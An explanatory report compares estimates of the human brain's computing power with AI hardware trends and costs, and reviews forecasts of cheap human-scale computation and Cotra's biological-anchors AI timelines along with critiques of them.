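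If developers eventually could no longer add chips or lengthen their training runs, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4 times a year. Another 1,600-fold increase would then take more than 20 years instead of five, and transistor counts would track training compute quite closely. If electricity were the limit instead, growth could be even slower, since Rubin does no more 16-bit operations per joule than the B200. Developers would then depend on shorter number formats.

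### From training to inference

Companies also use AI chips for inference, which means running finished models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used more computing for research and development than for inference in 2024, but used roughly equal amounts for each in 2025.

Anthropic's accounts show the opposite trend. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 44% of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. A chip shortage may be part of the reason, since Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it had. The research and internal use category also includes some inference, because it covers Anthropic's own staff using Claude. Post-training involves inference too, since a model has to generate many answers to learn from them.

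Final training runs account for a small part of spending on computing for research and development. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5's final run range from about $200 million to nearly $500 million, while OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, mostly on experiments. A company can therefore double its stock of transistors without doubling the compute used to train its next model.

Inference also depends more on memory and on the links between chips than training does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that accounts for both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

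## How much computing would match a human brain?

Nobody knows how much computing it would take to do everything a human brain does. Published estimates run from about 10¹² operations per second to 10⁴³ for simulating every molecule. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the fullest survey of the question. It concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. A single Rubin GPU does four times that in 16-bit arithmetic.

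### Why a neuron is not a transistor

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Rubin has 336 billion transistors. Comparing these counts means little, because a neuron does far more than a transistor and operates far less often. A neuron receives signals through 1,000 to 10,000 connections called synapses. Each signal raises or lowers the neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or weight. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse, or spike, to the neurons it connects to. The weights change with experience, and neuroscientists generally consider those changes central to learning.

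The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith puts the average at 0.1 to 1. Rubin's clock runs at about 2.3 billion cycles a second, so one adding circuit could handle billions of synapses in turn. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses received one spike a second, about 43,000 such circuits could do all the additions, provided the data reached them in time. Memory, by contrast, needs many transistors per synapse, since storing one synaptic weight in 8 bits of SRAM takes 48. Because no fixed number of transistors matches one synapse, most estimates count operations per second.

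### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with a piece of the nervous system whose job he could already program. The retina reports on about a million patches of an image, signalling edges and motion in each, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. Moravec (1998) multiplied these figures:

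100 instructions × 1 million patches × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. Carlsmith finds that the scaling factor could be as low as 1,000 if based on neurons or as high as a million if based on synapses. Even the ratio of volumes is uncertain, since by another measurement of the retina, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large. The same estimate of 10⁹ for the retina can therefore lead to anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

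Moravec also left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of retinal cells in animals. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks need about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s for each of the million cells that send signals to the brain, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

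Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher figure, because the researchers had not established how small a network would suffice. An image classifier with roughly human accuracy on a standard test needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. That is a thousandth of what the less compute-intensive retina model would need, although the classifier works on much smaller images and does not do everything a retina does.

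### Counting synaptic events

The most common method counts the signals that pass through synapses:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

If a human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each synapse receives one spike a second, and each spike takes one FLOP to process, then matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One FLOP per spike is the lowest plausible figure, since it covers only adding the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage.

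The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used this method in 1999 with a much higher rate. He multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second for each and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he gave 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for each of 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second. For matching the brain's functions, he gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. He got the 10¹⁵ figure by taking a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10⁸ calculations a second, and scaling it up to 10¹¹ neurons.

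Kurzweil's rate of 200 a second is hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith cites a calculation that if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Replacing Kurzweil's rate with one spike a second lowers his 1999 figure to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

### How much detail to simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) examines what it would take to copy a brain in software. The answer depends almost entirely on how detailed the copy is.

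| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² |
| Chemical reactions within cells | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

According to AI Impacts (2015), an AI forecasting research project, participants at the workshop considered 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ the most plausible levels. The poll was informal, and the participants had chosen to attend a meeting on brain emulation. The figures are also rough. Carlsmith points out that 10¹⁸ doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the list, which would multiply 10¹⁵ elements by 10 FLOP and 1,000 time steps a second, giving 10¹⁹.

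Copying a brain's mechanisms could take far more computing than doing what the brain does. Carlsmith illustrates this with NVIDIA's V100 chip, which has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 10⁹ clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's needs in the same way, although a model that left out something important could understate them.

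### Comparing communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts estimated how much the brain communicates, which avoids the question of what a synapse computes. Its unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark for how fast a machine can follow the links in a large network. In the brain, a spike passing through a synapse counts as one traversed edge. AI Impacts took 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

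The few computers in the comparison had about 1.7 billion traversed edges per second (TEPS) for each teraFLOP/s of arithmetic. A brain with the same ratio would perform about 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This is only a partly independent check on the previous method, because it starts from the same synapse counts and firing rates. It in effect allows about 600 FLOP per spike, a number that comes from how engineers built those computers. Using a machine that does more arithmetic for the same amount of communication would give a higher figure for the same brain. The TEPS range is still a useful measure of how much communication a brain-like machine might need.

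### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how much computing would match a human brain. He gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signals. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can imitate, as Moravec did. The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit. The communication method is the kind AI Impacts used, and Carlsmith did not vet it closely.

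He asked how much computing would be enough to match a human brain, which is easier to answer than how little would be enough. Counting the operations the brain performs gives an amount that would be enough, but another design might need fewer.

The mechanistic estimate has four parts:

- **Signals through synapses.** The brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, they take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure leaves room for modelling how the current at a synapse rises and fades, which one researcher put at 40 FLOP.
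- **Firing.** The model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith again allows 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, depending on the model.
- **Learning.** Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for changes in the synapses. Many of these changes are slow, and the standard method for training neural networks costs only about twice as much as running them.
- **Other signals.** The brain also uses slower chemical messengers and cells called glia. Carlsmith expects these to add little. There are about as many glia as neurons, and one study he cites estimates that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

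The cost of firing shows how much depends on the choice of model. The last column assumes 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks currents through the cell membrane | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
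| Neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith's overall range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He acknowledges that he did not work out the first three parts independently, but started from one FLOP per spike and allowed a margin of up to a hundredfold. Their close agreement is therefore not evidence that the range is right.

The limit method starts from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. By Landauer's formula, erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith quotes a ceiling of 2 × 10²² from Anders Sandberg, who used a lower energy per bit. This limits what the brain itself can do, but a digital computer might need many operations to imitate one physical process that the brain does with little energy. Carlsmith calls the limit argument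 persuasive but not airtight.

He puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He stresses that these are personal judgements, and he is a philosopher by training. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

### Could each neuron be a network of its own?

The most serious argument for a higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models add these signals together, but real dendrites can combine them in more complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. In a critique of Kurzweil's forecasts, Dettmers (2015) included computation in dendrites and estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

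In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The networks needed seven layers and about 10 million multiplications and additions per millisecond. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single small hidden layer was enough. The complexity therefore came from these receptors, which real neurons also have.

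Carlsmith doubts that this settles the question. A smaller network might do the same job, and the researchers were trying to predict the neuron's voltage and exact spike timing, which may not matter for what the brain achieves. It also doesn't follow that a neuron can do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it.

The branching shape of dendrites may also limit how much computing they add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one FLOP and a non-linear step takes ten. Adding all the inputs and applying one non-linear step takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step before the final one, takes 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Because the branches form a tree, they can't have more non-linear steps than inputs, which limits the total to about eleven times the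 FLOP needed without branches.

This argument works only if the model already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts computation only when a spike arrives, which is rare. If a computer had to update 100 or 1,000 parts of each neuron's dendrites every millisecond, the computing required could rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Updating every synapse each millisecond alone would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a simulation can skip the moments when nothing happens.

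Other findings suggest the range is too high. About ten variables can often describe the overall activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use many of them to represent something that a computer could store as one number. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one, and said that with more time, he would investigate this redundancy first.

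A limit on the signals in and out of a neuron does not by itself limit the computation inside it. Carlsmith gives an example from cryptography. The number RSA-240 is only about 800 bits long, but finding its two prime factors took around 900 years of processor time. Neurons are unlikely to be factoring numbers, so the example shows only that a small input and output can involve a lot of computation.

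### Memory and communication

A machine with enough FLOP/s could still lack the memory or communication needed to run a model of the brain. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the machine has enough of both, but he says that these are often the real bottleneck.

At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ weights take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights would take about 350 to 3,500 of them. A single Rubin does 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, well above Carlsmith's central figure, so in this example the machine's size depends on memory. Memory was also a problem for Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights. He had the computer regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead of storing it.

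Reading the weights could also be difficult. With 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes passing through synapses each second, the machine would have to read 10 to 1,000 terabytes of weights a second. The 350 GPUs can each read up to 22 terabytes a second, or about 7,700 together, but only from long, continuous stretches of memory. The spikes would require reading single bytes scattered across the memory, and many spikes would have to travel between chips.

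However, an AI system does not need to store one number per synapse. The brain has roughly 250 to 2,500 times as many synapses as Llama 3.1 405B has weights. This objection therefore applies more strongly to machines that copy the brain's structure than to those that only need to match its abilities.

### Enough computing is not enough

Computing power alone is not enough to reproduce an animal's behavior, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 360 million FLOP/s, which a modern computer can easily provide. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

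Tools for studying neurons have improved greatly since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists new kinds of microscopy, ways of controlling neurons with light, and modern machine learning. It also says that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation.

AI developers usually train their models, so they do not have to work out how the brain performs the same tasks. But training takes far more computing than running the trained model. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP for each image but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The gap is larger for language models. Llama 3.1 405B can write ten tokens a second with about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to run it at that speed for about 150,000 years.

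All of the brain estimates are for the computing needed to run a brain, including whatever learning it does along the way. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person's first thirty years of brain activity come to about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²² to 10²⁶ across Carlsmith's range. Training GPT-3 took about a third of 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times 10²⁴ FLOP.

That total is a poor guide to how much computing it would take to train an AI system to match a person. People learn many tasks from much less data than current AI systems use, so a system trained by today's methods might need far more computing. Evolution also shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, and the total for thirty years of brain activity excludes any computing needed to find that structure.

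## When does human-scale computation become cheap, and how much of that depends on transistors?

In late 2026, hardware that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $30,000 to buy or $3.50 an hour to rent. Carlsmith thinks that speed is probably enough to match a human brain, so by his central estimate human-scale computation already costs less than a skilled worker. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his range, it costs a hundred times as much and is still too expensive to compete with one. More transistors will help lower these costs, but the date when human-scale computation becomes cheaper than a skilled worker varies by decades depending on which brain estimate is used.

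### What it costs today

Forecasters have used two tests for "cheap". One is whether the hardware costs less than a fixed sum, such as the $1,000 that Moravec and Kurzweil chose. The other is whether an hour of computing costs less than an hour of human work. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) applied the second test with a wage of $50 to $100 an hour.

NVIDIA's H100 is no longer its newest accelerator, but many companies publish a price for it. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 teraFLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* lists a rental price of $3.49 an hour from October, close to the market median of about $3.39 in Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. The table uses $30,000 and $3.49, and its 40% columns assume the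 utilisation typical of large training runs.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100s at peak | Purchase | Rent per hour | H100s at 40% | Purchase | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | $300 | $0.04 | 0.025 | $760 | $0.09 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $30,000 | $3.50 | 2.5 | $76,000 | $8.80 |
| 10¹⁷ | 101 | $3.0 million | $350 | 253 | $7.6 million | $880 |

The purchase prices leave out the server, the building and the electricity, which rents have to cover. Rents also vary widely, from about $2 to $12 an hour according to Narahari. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $5.97 for prepaid capacity on Amazon's cloud service.

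A customer can rent 29 H100s for $100 an hour. At 40% utilisation, they do about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Buying gives a similar figure. Grace reasoned that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker is worth about $1 million, which buys 33 H100s, or 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. Hardware is therefore already cheap by the wage test if matching the brain takes less than about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

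The $1,000 test is far stricter. Grace pointed out that a $1,000 "brain" working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. A buyer would therefore gladly pay more than $1,000 for it.

Memory requirements could overturn these results for a machine that copies the brain's structure. Storing 100 terabytes of synaptic weights would take 1,250 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. They would cost $38 million to buy or $4,400 an hour to rent, even if one H100 could do all the arithmetic.

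### How fast computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI measured the performance per dollar of AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, using prices in 2025 dollars. It defined performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

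Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Three years of data with one large jump are a weak basis for a forecast, and longer records show slower growth. An earlier Epoch AI study found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years for all GPUs and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning.

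Forecasters have overestimated this rate before. In 2015 Grace put the price of computing at about $3 for each billion FLOP/s and expected it to fall tenfold every four years, which implies a fall of about 750-fold by late 2026. An H100 at $30,000 costs 3 cents for each billion FLOP/s, so the price fell 100-fold, or tenfold every six years or so. That is close to the rate Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008, which AI Impacts reports as tenfold growth in instructions per second per dollar every 5.6 years.

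### How much of the saving comes from transistors

Epoch AI's figures also show how much cheaper transistors contributed. NVIDIA's GB300, the Blackwell Ultra version of 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and gives about 37 times the performance per dollar. It has 208 billion transistors to the P100's 15.3 billion, or 13.6 times as many. A dollar therefore buys 2.5 times as many transistors, and each transistor does about 15 times as much:

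37 ≈ 2.5 (transistors per dollar) × 15 (performance per transistor)

Only a quarter of the improvement, measured in doublings, came from getting more transistors per dollar. The rest came mostly from matrix units and other design changes, which the extra transistors helped make possible.

Since the H100, more of the improvement in 16-bit performance per dollar has come from transistors. Epoch AI finds that the GB200, the first Blackwell version, gave 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar in late 2025. Performance per transistor in 16-bit arithmetic hardly changed between the two, so nearly all of that gain came from more transistors per dollar. The GB300 gave 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, but its further gain comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic. Its 16-bit speed is the same as the GB200's, so programs that need 16 bits don't benefit from that gain.

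### Why prices can rise while chips improve

The price of renting an H100 can rise even though its transistor count is fixed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, this 38% rise cancelled about ten months of progress for renters. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to a surge in demand from AI companies that had just raised money. Memory, data-centre space and gas turbines also became more expensive, and customers with on-demand GPUs would not give them up.

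NVIDIA's profit margin is another reason the price of computing does not follow the cost of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 gave 4.4 times. Epoch AI prices these two chips at what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, but prices the H100 at what customers pay NVIDIA. An outside customer would probably pay much more for a TPU than Google does. Even so, competition that cut NVIDIA's margins could lower prices more than a new manufacturing process would.

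### How far each assumption moves the date

Carlsmith's estimates of 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If performance per dollar doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, making up that difference takes 27 to 33 years. Even at Epoch AI's latest rate, it takes 23 years. The next table shows the same calculation for other uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | Factor | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every 2.5 years |
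|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 27 | 33 |
| Affordable price, $1,000 or $1 million | 1,000 | 20 | 25 |
| Rent, $2 or $12 an hour | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Transistors per package in 2036, 1.6 or 7.4 trillion | 4.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Utilisation, 40% or 100% | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

The transistor row covers the full range of 2036 projections given earlier and assumes that price-performance would change in proportion to transistor count. Even so, switching from the most pessimistic roadmap to the most optimistic moves the date by only about five years, while switching between defensible estimates of the brain's computation can move it by thirty.

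Starting from H100 prices and 40% utilisation, the doubling times of 1.7 and 2.5 years give these dates:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Rent below $50 an hour | Purchase below $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | already | already |
| 10¹⁵ | already | 2037–42 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2034–37 | 2049–59 |

Starting from Blackwell's better price-performance would make the future dates one or two years earlier. The later dates are much less reliable, because they depend on today's rate of improvement lasting for decades.

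### Were Moravec and Kurzweil right?

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that computers able to do 10¹⁴ instructions per second would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed sooner, but thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

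Moravec's date was about right for arithmetic. By Epoch AI's average, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought at most 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second. But no one can buy a thirtieth of an H100, and matrix arithmetic is less flexible than the instructions Moravec counted. He made this distinction himself. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, but it could run only 10⁹ instructions per second on general tasks.

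Moravec also expected a brain-like computer to need 100 terabytes of memory, and his forecast that $1,000 would buy that much has failed. A $1,000 share of an H100 includes less than 3 gigabytes. Ordinary memory is cheaper, but 100 terabytes of it still costs far more than $1,000.

In 2009 Moravec became more cautious. Grace quotes him as writing that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. For AI chips, his original date has proved more accurate than the revised one.

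Kurzweil was too optimistic about when human-scale computation would become cheap. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he said that the semiconductor industry's projections implied 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 by around 2020. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of that in 16-bit arithmetic, and about a thirtieth even in 4-bit. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, finds that Kurzweil's own data also fell about a hundredfold short in 2023. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the 16-bit figure will reach 10¹⁶ in about 2037, about 17 years late.

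The projections Kurzweil relied on may explain part of his error, since the industry's 2001 roadmap forecast clock speeds seven times higher than chips reached. His later target looks out of reach too. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. Reaching that would take a further 300-fold improvement in calculations per dollar from the end of 2025, even if 4-bit operations count as calculations.

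Grace's dates for more detailed simulations also look too early. She expected 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating individual neurons and their spikes, to cost $100 an hour by 2027. In late 2026 it costs about $3,500 an hour, assuming the hardware runs at peak speed.

### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when people could afford to run a brain-sized computer. Earlier forecasts like theirs left out the cost of training. In a 2020 draft report that became the most influential forecast of its kind, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's.

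The model has four inputs. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when:

training requirement ÷ algorithmic progress ≤ spending × FLOP per dollar

The training requirement is the number of FLOP the training run would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew this number, so Cotra estimated it from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's summary gives the median and weight of each anchor.

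| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
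| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is well above the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra raised it because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and because a low figure would imply that AI systems of the time already had a good chance of being transformative. For the evolution figure, she assumed an average of 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

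The three neural-network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing as the brain for the same amount of experience. They differ in the "effective horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The effect is clear almost at once if the model predicts the next word, but might take months to show if it runs a company. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium one from there to 12 days, and the long one from there to 32 years. She considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

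For the other inputs, Cotra assumed that:

- the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold;
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country;
- better algorithms halve the training requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

Together, these gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

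In a simplified version of the model, with algorithms improving twofold every 2.5 years, Cotra's three trends add up to 1.3 doublings a year, or about 35 doublings between 2025 and 2052. To show how much each input matters, the table changes one at a time and holds the rest fixed.

| Change | New median | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement 100 times lower | 2047 | 5 years earlier |
| Price of computing halves every 1.7 years | 2049 | 3 years earlier |
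| Price of computing stops falling in 2025 | 2064 | 12 years later |
| Spending doubles every year | 2044 | 8 years earlier |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2039 | 13 years earlier |

This version ignores Cotra's limits on each trend, so it overstates the effect of spending in particular, which can't double every year for two decades. It still shows that faster hardware progress would have changed her date very little. Even a complete halt in hardware progress would have delayed the date by only about as much as a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought it forward.

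The choice of anchor affects the date more than any of these. Compared with the medium-horizon anchor, the lifetime anchor gives a date about 17 years earlier, and the evolution anchor gives one about 17 years later. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and expresses doubt that the report should reduce anyone's uncertainty much.

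### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the whole method was unsound. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In his account, when it arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first from a graph, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

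Yudkowsky compared the method to predicting AGI from energy use. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do an enormous number of operations in parallel. A chip can work in sequence, and some tasks need far fewer operations when done that way.

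He also thought the error was predictable. Researchers rarely forget efficient methods, so an estimate that assumes today's methods will usually be too high. He noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away, which fits Platt's law, the tendency of forecasts to place human-level AI thirty years away whenever they are made.

Defenders of the model replied that it gives a rough upper limit on the arrival date of transformative AI. If training one huge model would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can afford to do it, and sooner if someone finds a cheaper way. The date can then be useful even if the first transformative system is nothing like the one Cotra described. Yudkowsky answered that the huge model might not work, because he suspected that scaled-up versions of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond its level.

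Events have favoured each side on different points. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, notes that bigger training runs kept producing better models and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Both points support Cotra's approach. But the review now considers a date in the 2050s implausible, which favours Yudkowsky, who had argued for an earlier one. The closest he comes to giving a number in *Biological Anchors*, an earlier article on the same dispute, is a half-serious even bet on 2030.

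### What went wrong with the forecast

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came close on hardware prices and spending, but her big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the review, using Epoch AI's data, puts the rate at about threefold a year. The review also counts longer training runs, which Cotra left out. Overall, effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

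Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. By 2019, the best model needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The compute needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't test improvements directly on a system that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

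Revisions have mostly made the forecast date earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast recent progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. According to the 2026 review, Davidson's model gives 2030 when updated with Epoch AI's figures.

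Newer forecasts have replaced the biological anchors with measurements of AI systems. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training compute grows, to set a limit on the training requirement. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. These forecasts don't require an estimate of the brain's computing, but they depend on the assumption that a trend in text prediction or coding tasks carries over to everything else.

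### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Algorithmic progress of threefold a year is at the low end of recent estimates. Other researchers have put it at about 6 times a year, or between 16 and 60 times. At threefold a year, algorithms contribute nearly three times as many doublings as hardware price-performance, which improves 49% a year.

The spread comes partly from the choice of task. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that apparent progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and tasks at the frontier. Matching AlexNet's accuracy was an easy task by 2019, and the gain there was only about 1.7-fold a year.

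Estimates also differ in what they include. Narrow estimates count only changes that make training more efficient on the same kind of data. Broader ones also count better data, post-training, and training on a larger model's answers. The highest estimates compare a frontier model with later, smaller models that reach the same score. Matching an earlier model's score can be much cheaper than reaching it first, so these rates are a poor guide to how quickly the frontier will move.

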